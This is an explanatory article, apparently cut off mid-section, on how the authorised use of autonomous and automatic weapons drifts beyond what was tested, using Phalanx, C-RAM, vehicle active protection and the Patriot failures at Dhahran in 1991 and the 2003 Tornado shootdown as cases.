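# How the permitted use of autonomous weapons widens after they prove useful

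## What is an engagement envelope, and what counts as widening it?

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that detects enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Some warships and bases have guns or missiles with an automatic mode, in which the system detects, ranks and fires on threats unless a person stops it. More recently, makers have built some of these abilities into small attack drones so that they can keep operating when radio jamming cuts them off from their pilots.

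Autonomous weapons usually enter service with limits. For example, a commander may allow automatic fire only during an attack, or only against rockets. A weapon's engagement envelope consists of the targets it may attack without a new human decision, and the places, times and conditions in which it may attack them. Widening the envelope means adding to any of these, whether through new software, a new order or new habits of use. These are working terms, not official ones. Limits can also hold or tighten, so the subject includes weapons kept well within their capabilities as well as those whose use drifts beyond what anyone has tested.

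### What the envelope consists of

US rules contain most of the elements of an engagement envelope, though they don't group them under a single name. The main text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires a weapon to finish its attack within a period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. The directive also lists the changes that can take an approved weapon outside its approval: different algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures.

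From these one can draw up six dimensions of an envelope:

- target class: incoming rockets, radar transmitters, tanks, or anything that moves on a road
- area: a ring around a base, a box on a map, a stretch of front
- duration: how long a crew may leave automatic mode on, or how long a drone may search before it must give up
- threat conditions: what has to be happening before the weapon may fire, and which enemy tricks, such as jamming or decoys, it must cope with
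- surroundings: light, weather, clutter, and the presence of civilians or friendly forces
- the remaining human task: choosing the target, confirming it, watching with a hand on the stop button, or only switching the weapon on

The dimensions interact, so changing one can enlarge another, even if no order changes the second. A drone that flies at 100 km/h can reach any point within about 17 km if it is permitted to search for ten minutes. With an hour, it can reach any point within 100 km, which is 36 times the area, unless someone has also set a geographic boundary.

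### Four sets that are easy to confuse

An engagement envelope has four versions: what the weapon is capable of, what it has done in trials, what orders permit it to do, and what it has done in actual use. A statement that a weapon "works against drones at night" may refer to any of them.

The capability set is everything that the hardware and software enable the weapon to attack by itself, including things nobody wants it to attack. A gun that can track a small object flying towards it can generally track a friendly drone too. The tested set covers the conditions in which testers have tried the weapon and found its behaviour acceptable. The authorised set is what the responsible officials and commanders permit, and the actual-use set is what crews do with the weapon.

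In a well-run force the four nest inside one another. Write *C* for capability, *T* for tested, *A* for authorised and *U* for actual use, and the desired order is

$$U \subseteq A \subseteq T \subseteq C.$$

Crews stay within their orders, the orders stay within what testers have checked, and the tests cover part of what the machine can do. The Department of Defense comes close to demanding this by requiring combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or a function, to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval, and with their operators' training.

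Autonomy creep occurs when *A* or *U* grows past *T* in small steps and nobody reviews the large change they add up to. If an official reviews the whole change, knows that the tests do not cover it and accepts the risk because a base is under attack, the envelope has widened beyond the tested set, perhaps unwisely, but this is not autonomy creep.

Whether a step counts as widening depends largely on what reviewers compare it with. Under Directive 3000.09, they compare each version with the one senior officials last approved, so small changes should add up until they count. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that US defence secretary Pete Hegseth, aiming for speed, limited repeat reviews in a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use case unless a material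 change creates new risk. This avoids duplicate work, and the department maintains that the memo doesn't change the existing rules on operational use. But whether a change is material depends on which earlier version reviewers use for comparison. If they compare each version only with the one just before it, they can find every change immaterial even when the system has moved far from the version that last had a full review.

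A weapon's actual use can be much narrower than its capability, as is reportedly the case with the Altius 600 and 700 drones made by Anduril, a US defence company. The drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning a person who supervises and can intervene. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator still makes the final decision. Because this account comes from the maker, it is better evidence of how Anduril wants the drone used than of how soldiers use it.

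The Turkish Kargu-2 drone may be a case of the opposite kind. A 2021 United Nations report discussed its use, without a data link to an operator, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya's civil war. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is supposed to carry out the strikes. If the analysts are right, the drone was used beyond its maker's stated concept, but that would not show whether the commanders on the spot had authorised it.

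Actual use (*U*) is the hardest of the four sets to observe, sometimes even for the weapon's own managers, who can only guess at it without monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

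Discussing future autonomy does not change any of the sets. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets and added a chapter on the future, which anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The chapter suggests how the authorised set might change, but it does not give crews any new permissions.

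### Three routes, and an invented gun

An envelope can widen because engineers change the software, because someone with authority changes an order or a setting, or because crews change their habits. New software normally has a version number and a release date, and an order is usually on paper or in a log. But a change in habits may go unrecorded until an accident investigator asks how the crew had been working.

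In an invented example, a base has four guns that shoot down incoming rockets. Testers tried them in automatic mode against rockets, in daylight, with one supervisor watching each gun. The base commander permits automatic mode only under those conditions.

First, the enemy starts to send drones. The maker supplies software that recognises them, testers run a daylight trial against them, with one supervisor per gun, the commander extends the order, and the crews follow it. All four sets grow, so this counts as widening, and nothing is wrong with it.

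Then drones begin to arrive after dark. The radar works as well at night as by day, so the guns need no new software and the capability set does not change. The commander signs an order that permits automatic mode at night. The authorised and actual-use sets grow, but the tested set does not. Supervisors in the daylight trials could check a radar track against a camera picture, which they cannot do at night.

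Finally, the base runs short of staff. Without an order, one supervisor gets used to watching all four guns from a single desk because they have worked well for months. Only the actual-use set grows, and it now extends past the authorised set as well as the tested one.

Three conditions with two options each (rocket or drone, day or night, one gun or four per supervisor) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The table shows how many of these each set contains, which makes the drift visible.

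| Step in the invented example | Route | Capability | Tested | Authorised | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, by day, one supervisor per gun | Starting point | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drones added | New software | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Night added | New order | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| One supervisor for four guns | New habit | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The capability set starts at four because the guns could always have fired at rockets in the dark, or with a supervisor looking elsewhere. Each step doubles actual use and has a sensible reason behind it. By the end, testers have covered two of the eight combinations in which the guns fire. Even if they added a night trial with one supervisor per gun and a separate daylight trial with one supervisor for four guns, they would not have tested one supervisor for four guns at night, the combination that should worry the commander most. If a supervisor has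 eight seconds between the alarm and the first shot, and all four guns raise the alarm together, the supervisor has two seconds for each gun.

The count gives every combination equal weight, though some matter more than others. It also doesn't account for tests becoming outdated, which can happen even when nobody changes the weapon. If the enemy introduces a drone that looks like a bird on radar, the earlier trials no longer represent the drones the guns face, and the tested set has in effect shrunk. On paper, the Department of Defense requires the service that owns a weapon to watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more testing.

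All three routes can also narrow the envelope. A patch can remove a target type, an order can switch automatic mode off near an airport, and a crew that has seen a bad engagement may stop trusting the setting.

### How a use can cross a category without new hardware

US policy sorts these weapons into categories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), they rest mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets and deciding to attack, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. The Department of Defense defines them as follows:

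- An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon. Its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may track targets, put them in order, time the shot and steer itself over the last part of the flight, as long as the choice of target stays with the operator.

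The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The 2023 version drops "human" from the definition, but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to have little effect.

A more important difference in wording is that an autonomous weapon is defined by what it *can* do, while a semi-autonomous weapon is defined by how its users *intend* to employ it. The same drone can count as semi-autonomous one week and autonomous the next if its orders change.

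The directive counts "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones an operator has selected. The classification therefore depends partly on procedure. A crew that starts firing these missiles towards places where there is probably something worth hitting is letting the seeker select the target, even though the missile and launcher haven't changed. Similarly, the invented gun is operator-supervised by design, but a supervisor with two seconds per gun may not be able to stop a mistaken engagement in time, in which case the label no longer describes how the gun is used.

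Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revised directive left key terms ambiguous, and "specific target group" seems to be one such term. The directive describes it as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, rather than a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. The term becomes harder to apply once the tanks in that formation drive away.

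Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the attack looks semi-autonomous because a person has picked a particular formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

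One argument for yes is that the operator did choose these tanks and the search has a boundary. If there are no other tanks for miles, "any tank in the box" and "a tank from that formation" refer to the same vehicles, but only by chance. A tank at 30 km/h covers 10 km in 20 minutes, so a box large enough to hold the scattered formation may well hold other vehicles too. Unless the drones have followed each tank continuously, their software can at best recognise that an object is a tank, not that it came from that formation. In practice the drones are then attacking a class of target within an area, which the directive excludes from the definition. Just Security adds that if such an attack broke the law of war, it would be unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

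The directive partly answers this by requiring a weapon that cannot finish the attack as intended to break off or ask the operator again. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon can only break off. But the rule depends on what the commander intended, and a commander who intended to attack "that formation, or whatever is left of it" has not settled how far the drones may search. The rule's wording may change. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, although no revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026.

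This can be done without modifying the drones, by changing one line in the order from "if the formation has dispersed, break off" to "if the formation has dispersed, search the box". On the stricter reading, that change turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. US policy does not forbid such weapons, as the Congressional Research Service stresses, but with some exceptions it requires top Pentagon officials to approve them first.

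## How did automatic defensive modes spread to new threats and places?

The exceptions include weapons that defend ships, bases and vehicles against attacks too fast for a person to approve each shot. Navies accepted automatic fire for this purpose decades before the directive. In October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the loss alarmed navies worldwide because they had prepared to shoot down piloted aircraft, not small missiles flying low over the water. One American response was Phalanx, a 20 mm gun with its own radars and computer, which went to sea in 1980.

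Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the usual justification for automatic modes, which is that a defence that waits for a person to approve each engagement fires too late. They add that armed forces had kept the uses narrow: the weapons protected ships, vehicles and bases with people in them, attacked missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than people, and had supervisors close enough to disable them by hand. A supervisor may be too slow to prevent the first mistaken engagement but can still prevent the next. In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed to another condition, that few civilians are usually nearby.

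Even advocates of tighter rules tend to accept that some defensive systems must act faster than a human can decide. ARI, a US policy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but it exempted time-critical defensive systems.

The case for automatic fire depends on short warning times, machine targets, open surroundings and a supervisor within reach. A new use of the same gun may meet only some of these conditions.

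### The Phalanx loop

Once a crew has loaded the gun and put it in automatic mode, it needs no further command. Its search radar scans each direction 90 times a minute. When the radar picks up an object, the software starts a track and checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum, which operators can adjust by hand. If the object passes these checks, the software ranks it against any other threats, up to six at a time, and a second radar locks on.

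When the gun opens fire, the second radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it. The gun keeps firing until the target vanishes from the radar, or breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. It then turns to the next threat or stops.

The table shows how little time this leaves. The distances come from NavWeaps and are all treated as nautical miles. The times assume one missile flying just below the speed of sound (300 metres a second) and one at twice the speed of sound (680 metres a second).

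| Distance from the ship | What the gun does | Time left, slower missile | Time left, faster missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | Search radar detects the missile and tracking starts | 62 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 5 miles | Second radar locks on | 31 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 2 miles | Gun opens fire | 12 seconds | 5 seconds |

A missile that the radar picks up late leaves less time to respond. The gun's maximum effective range is only about 1.5 km, which the slower missile covers in five seconds.

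None of the checks establishes that the object is a missile. Phalanx cannot read the transponder signals that identify friendly aircraft, and *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reports that few guns of this type can. Air-defence crews generally compensate by entering the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to define zones where firing is safe. During an attack at sea, little other than a missile is likely to fly fast towards the ship, so crude checks may be good enough there, but they are less reliable in busier airspace.

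*Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a presentation for the gun's maker, Raytheon, lists "recommend fire" as a separate stage of the loop before "gun fire". A crew that wants to approve each engagement can do so between the two stages.

Crews do not always switch on a weapon's automatic mode. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was on standby in 1987 when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

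Air-defence systems such as the land-based Patriot generally offer an automatic mode and one in which an operator must approve every launch and may have several chances to influence the engagement. Crews using Aegis, the combat system on major US warships, can also choose how much to delegate. Aegis can carry out both offensive and defensive missions, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report that commanders reserve its full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. If so, they authorise that mode against far fewer kinds of target than the system can attack. The evidence is thin, however. Boulanin and Verbruggen rely on a 2005 conference paper about simulation, and they found too little public information to compare the rules for different systems in detail.

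### More difficult missiles, then small boats

Phalanx's targets extended slightly beyond missiles from early on. An undated U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists them as anti-ship cruise missiles and fixed-wing aircraft.

The US Navy first extended the Phalanx gun's automatic mode to missiles that were harder to stop. After French-built Exocets hit several British ships in the 1982 Falklands War, the Navy put the gun on a test ship, the former USS Stoddard, in November 1983. For a year, testers tried it against all kinds of targets, including live warheads. The lessons went into the Block 1 version, which the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) dates to 1988. A later variant, Block 1A, had a new computer and software for missiles that dive or turn sharply.

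This step widened only one of the six dimensions of an engagement envelope, the threat conditions. The target was still a missile and the gun was still at sea. The main safeguard was the test ship, but the first of these guns entered service before the Block 1 trials ended in early 1990.

Block 1B, which the Navy first installed in 1999, can fire at many more kinds of target. The Navy's list includes small fast surface craft, helicopters and drones. Engineers added a stabilised infrared camera, and the gun fires at these targets at 3,000 rounds a minute instead of 4,500.

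The camera matters because a fishing boat and a boat full of explosives may both head straight for a warship, so course and speed aren't enough to tell them apart. Someone has to look, and there is some evidence that the Navy required a person to do so. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) lists the camera together with the words "man-in-the-loop". Consistent with this, the Navy says that Phalanx "automatically" engages missiles and high-speed aircraft, but only that Block 1B adds the ability to counter boats, helicopters and drones. Neither source is an order to a crew, and Martin lists human approval and autonomous operation as options for Block 1B without tying either to particular targets. A person probably approved fire on small boats, but these descriptions cannot show what happened on a given ship.

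The makers' target lists are longer than the Navy's. Martin's slide lists jet skis, several types of helicopter and a swimmer under a heading that calls the gun "proven" against such threats. But the slide is also labelled "Track Only Op", so an entry may mean only that the sensors could follow the object. Firing automatically at a swimmer would break with the practice of attacking only machines, but the slide doesn't suggest that anyone had authorised crews to do so. General Dynamics' sales brochure, *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024), adds surface mines and small terrorist aircraft but gives no evidence that the gun has been used against them.

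### Ashore, with a person in the loop

In June 2004, US commanders in Iraq asked for a way to destroy mortar rounds before they landed on bases. Phalanx was a candidate because, according to the military news site StrategyPage (*Air Defense*, 2005), it had proved able to hit 155 mm artillery shells in flight.

Bloodsworth (2010), who headed testing for the Army's counter-rocket, artillery and mortar programme, gives the timeline in *C-RAM*. The Army held a demonstration in Arizona in November 2004, and in January 2005 the programme briefed the results to the Navy secretary, the deputy defence secretary and the Army's second-ranking general. Fielding of the gun began in April. The Pentagon test office's assessment for fiscal year 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, puts the first gun at a base in Iraq in May, 11 months after the request.

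This step added mortar shells and rockets to the gun's targets and moved it to a base on land, with many more people and friendly aircraft nearby. Yet the gun barely changed. Martin claims that 99.9% of the gun mount's hardware was common to the land and ship versions. StrategyPage reports that engineers modified the software to detect objects as small as an 82 mm mortar shell, linked the gun to a radar that locates mortars, and put it on a trailer with its own power and cooling.

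Several safeguards came with the move to land. A ship's Phalanx fires solid metal penetrators, which fall into the sea if they miss. On land, crews fired explosive rounds that self-destruct in the air. Martin claims on one slide that these rounds eliminate collateral damage, but on another only that they reduce it. The second claim is easier to believe, since the fragments still fall to the ground. Martin also asks for programmable sectors in which the gun will not fire. Bloodsworth says that no modification reached the field without a safety confirmation from the Army's test centre and a report on its capabilities and limitations.

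The most important safeguard was human approval. *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009) describes how the Army trained Navy technicians to work the guns. Soldiers in an operations cell approved firing, and the gun operators then made a last check that the target was not a coalition aircraft. *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond* (Alperin, 2009) reported from Victory Base in Iraq that any incoming mortar round "must be confirmed" before the gun would fire.

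Brabenec's account is the better evidence, because Alperin's wording doesn't make clear whether a person had to agree or only a second radar. Both accounts are Army news stories from 2009, and practice may have differed at other bases or in the first years. Martin lists an autonomous setting for the land version too, so the mode existed, but neither story describes a crew using it.

On this evidence, the gun could attack more kinds of target in more crowded surroundings, but under tighter human control, because a person had to approve attacks rather than only supervise them.

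The consequences of wrongly firing or wrongly holding fire explain the difference better than extra time does. Ignoring air resistance, a mortar shell fired at 45 degrees towards a base 3 km away is in the air for about 25 seconds, and the radars need some of that to calculate its path. The slower missile in the table takes more than a minute from first detection. A gun at a base could wrongly fire on the helicopters that come and go around it, and Boulanin and Verbruggen consider wrongful engagements and collateral damage more likely on land than at sea. Holding fire is also less dangerous on a base, where the same radars set off alarms that send people to cover, than on a ship, whose crew cannot get out of the way of a missile. If this is right, the familiar argument about reaction time is incomplete, because armed forces also seem to weigh how bad each kind of error would be.

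Phalanx moved ashore before it had destroyed anything in battle. Bloodsworth dates the first combat interception by any Phalanx, at sea or on land, to March 2006, some 26 years after the gun entered service. Commanders therefore extended its use to land on the strength of trials. Success in combat may have helped it spread further. NavWeaps reports that by 2008 more than 30 of the land systems protected bases across the US military's Middle East command, and a spokesman for Raytheon, which makes the system, put the number of attacks defeated at 105.

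British forces also used the guns. Forces News' *Frightening Footage From Phalanx Battery Emerges* shows a Royal Artillery unit firing at incoming mortar rounds in Basra. The footage does not establish whether a person or the system gave the command to fire.

Tactics and procedures for using the guns matured more slowly than the guns themselves. The Pentagon's test office called the rapid testing effective and the system very effective at reducing casualties, but in 2006 it described the units' tactics and procedures as ad hoc, developed partly in demonstrations and partly in Iraq. Crews were therefore still working out part of the authorised use after the weapon arrived.

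### Drones change the argument

Drones were on the Phalanx target list well before cheap attack drones became common. Martin's slides from 2007 include them, and the Navy says the 1999 version can counter them. Extending Phalanx from missiles and mortars to drones may therefore not have required a new gun, which also makes the change hard to date.

Phalanx may still need a new setting to engage small drones. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.44* (2022), a manual on short-range air defence, lists small drones as targets and warns that they are hard to detect, track and engage because they fly slowly, reflect little radar energy and give off little heat. The smallest group normally flies at less than 100 knots, under a fifth of the speed of the slower missile in the table. Phalanx ignores objects below its minimum speed. If a drone flies slower than that, an operator has to lower the minimum, which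 widens the target class without new hardware but may also let in birds and light aircraft.

Slow drones also weaken the argument that people react too slowly. At 100 knots, a drone takes six minutes to cover 10 nautical miles. A radar may not detect a small drone until it is much closer, but even the last 2 km take nearly 40 seconds, which is often enough for a person to look at a camera picture and decide whether to fire. The better argument for automatic fire is that many weapons may arrive at once. According to the Army manual, defenders should expect attacks in which drones, missiles and shells arrive almost together from different directions to overwhelm them. A person who can approve a shot at one drone in 40 seconds may not be able to approve shots at 20 in that time.

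Commanders could therefore limit automatic fire to attacks with more threats than the crew can handle. Permission to use it against any drone would be much wider, covering even a single slow drone that the crew has time to handle themselves. An exemption like ARI's would raise the same problem, because its drafters would have to define when a drone attack is time-critical.

The manual leaves engagement decisions to individual crews, since their weapons may be many miles from headquarters. This moves the decision down the chain of command but does not let software make it. Under Hegseth's September 2026 memo, a repeat of the safety review could depend on whether a lower speed limit counts as a "material change."

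The land-based guns remain in use two decades after they first arrived in Iraq. *Phalanx Weapon System Conducts Pre-Action Calibration Firing Exercise at Al-Tanf Garrison* (Brown, 2025) shows a crew calibrating one in Syria in February 2025, and *Land Phalanx Weapon System Crew Optimizes Defense Capabilities* (Boyington, 2025) shows the same work in Erbil, Iraq, that July. The footage is evidence that crews kept the deployed guns ready, but not of which mode crews choose when drones attack, there or in the Red Sea, Ukraine or the Gulf. Similarly, an "autonomous" setting in a maker's brochure for a newer counter-drone gun is evidence only of what the gun can do, until an order or an account of an engagement shows that crews may use the setting or have used it.

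### Vehicles that shoot back

Active protection systems extend automatic defence to armoured vehicles. Sensors detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile, a computer works out its speed and path, and the system fires a small projectile or a shotgun-like blast at it. The earliest system in Boulanin and Verbruggen's data dates from 1978.

The time to react is much shorter than at sea. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker launches it from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, that distance falls to 10 metres. A person cannot approve or even supervise a particular shot at these speeds. All 17 models in their data can complete the whole sequence alone, and the crew can only switch the system on, override it or shut it down.

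Coverage has widened over time. The Soviet Drozd protected only the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so crews had to turn the turret to protect another side. According to 2017 reports, Afghanit, a newer Russian system, had a radar that covered all 360 degrees, though it was still awaiting installation. Full coverage removes a blind spot but also lets the system fire towards soldiers or civilians on any side of the vehicle.

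Limits on a defensive system can tighten when it moves to a new platform, as the Israeli system Trophy shows. A tank's crew can turn Trophy off, but on an unmanned vehicle, published details suggest that it shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its remote operator. The designers apparently chose to leave the vehicle unprotected rather than let the weapon operate unsupervised, which is an easier choice when no crew is at risk.

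Boulanin and Verbruggen found clear reports of active protection systems being used in combat only by Israel and Russia. Israel reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when its tanks had the Trophy system, than in Lebanon in 2006, and Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties. Because the two wars were fought against different enemies, the comparison does not show how much of the difference in losses was due to Trophy.

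The United States pioneered the technology but held back for decades because of concerns including very short reaction times, enemy countermeasures and danger to civilians and friendly troops near the vehicle. By 2017 it was speeding up purchases, probably because anti-tank weapons had spread and Russia had become more active in Eastern Europe.

### How many countries have them

In February 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with systems that had a human-supervised autonomous mode, including some systems still in development. In November 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries with automatic air-defence systems, 63 of which had more than one type. The heading of their map also covers "semi-automatic" systems. Because the two counts used different criteria, they don't show that the number of countries tripled in under three years. *Automation in Military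 Operations* (2022), from the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, repeats the 2017 figure of 89.

Boulanin and Verbruggen name ten countries that had developed or bought vehicles with active protection systems. They include the United States, although they also write that it had never formally acquired or fielded such a system. The list is based on equipment, so a country can appear on it even if its crews have never switched on the automatic mode outside an exercise.

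## What went wrong when defensive systems left their tested conditions?

The US Army has twice used the Patriot, its main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, in wartime conditions that its designers had not planned for, with fatal results. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in February 1991, a battery failed to fire at an Iraqi missile, which then killed 28 American soldiers. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

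Both times, the Army had changed how it used the Patriot without adequate reverification (repeating tests and safety analysis after a weapon, its use or its surroundings change). In 1991, nobody had worked out how long the computer could run before it became too inaccurate. By 2003, testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, but the Army had neither fully corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

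### A hundred hours at Dhahran

Engineers designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the Army used it against Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound, and generally left the batteries in permanent positions. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, the Army changed the software six times during the conflict to adapt the system. The Army focused mostly on the new target and much less on the longer running time.

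When the radar detects an object that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict its next position. The radar then processes only the signals from a small region, called the range gate, around that position. If the radar detects the object inside the gate, the system treats it as a confirmed Scud and can engage it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the target.

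The prediction therefore depends on the clock, which counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is a recurring fraction (0.000110011...), and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short. GAO's figures match a value cut off after 23 binary places, which makes each tick too short by

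$$0.1 - \frac{838{,}860}{2^{23}} \approx 0.000000095 \text{ seconds}.$$

There are 36,000 ticks in an hour, so the clock lost about 0.0034 seconds an hour. After 100 hours, it was about a third of a second behind.

| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
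| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The range-gate shifts GAO reports imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours closer to 575 metres. The discrepancy doesn't matter in practice, because the Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours.

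The effects of the two changes in use multiplied. After four hours, the clock error displaces the predicted position of an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound by about 9 metres, which hardly mattered in the system's original role. In the new role, the system ran 25 times as long against a target two and a half times as fast, so the displacement was more than 60 times as large, enough to disable the system.

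The Army received a warning on 11 February 1991, when the Alabama office that managed the Patriot got Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours of continuous running. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their batteries, but US commanders had decided not to because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Army therefore had less information about its own batteries.

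Since the error grows in proportion to running time, a 20% shift after eight hours means a 50% shift after 20 hours. Army officials did not use the data to calculate this. They considered the Israeli case unusual and assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how many hours that meant.

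The deaths might have been prevented if that message had included a limit on how many hours the computer could run between restarts. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have limited the shift to 55 metres and kept a battery out of action for less than five minutes a day.

On 25 February, the battery protecting Dhahran Air Base had been running for more than 100 hours and did not engage the Scud that struck the barracks. The attack killed 28 people, and the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that it wounded 97 others. The corrected software arrived the next day.

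According to GAO, the Army said that wartime transport caused the delay. *Machine Failing* (2024), which compares four cases of military software, puts more weight on the specialists' belief that nobody would run the computer for so long, which led them to give the correction a low priority. The vague message fits the second explanation better, because transport problems would not explain why it was vague. The Army later ran an endurance test to check whether long running times caused other problems.

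### How the automatic mode became normal

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, considers that much automation reasonable for nuclear war, but not for the lower and more crowded airspace where the Patriot operates. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode, and Hawley had taken part in early studies that found the software unreliable in ambiguous situations.

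The Gulf War weakened that restriction. Ballistic missiles left too little time for an operator to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Afterwards, according to Hawley, the Army came to rely on automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training.

This confidence rested on Patriot's disputed success against Scuds. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long argument over how well the system had worked, in which two scientists at MIT disagreed with two official Army studies.

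*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the Army's human-factors work on the Patriot missile system, reports that a series of operational tests had exposed errors in how the software classified objects. Software upgrades did not fully address the errors, and training and procedures did not cover them. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. Hawley had warned against the Army's course in a 1992 paper, so he has an interest in being proved right, but he also cites test results.

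The result was close to autonomy creep. Hawley writes that developers and users "edged into" the situation of 2003 "by degrees", as each upgrade moved operators from controlling the system toward supervising it. But he also says the Army chose to rely on the automatic mode after the Gulf War, so not every step was inadvertent. The Army failed to properly review how these changes together affected the crew's job.

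### The Tornado

In 2003 the Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

Early on 23 March, local time, a Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, says the Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly transponder should reply automatically. The crew fired after the equipment received no reply.

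The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing and may be counting from a later point. If the crew did have a minute, they could have waited a little, and the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

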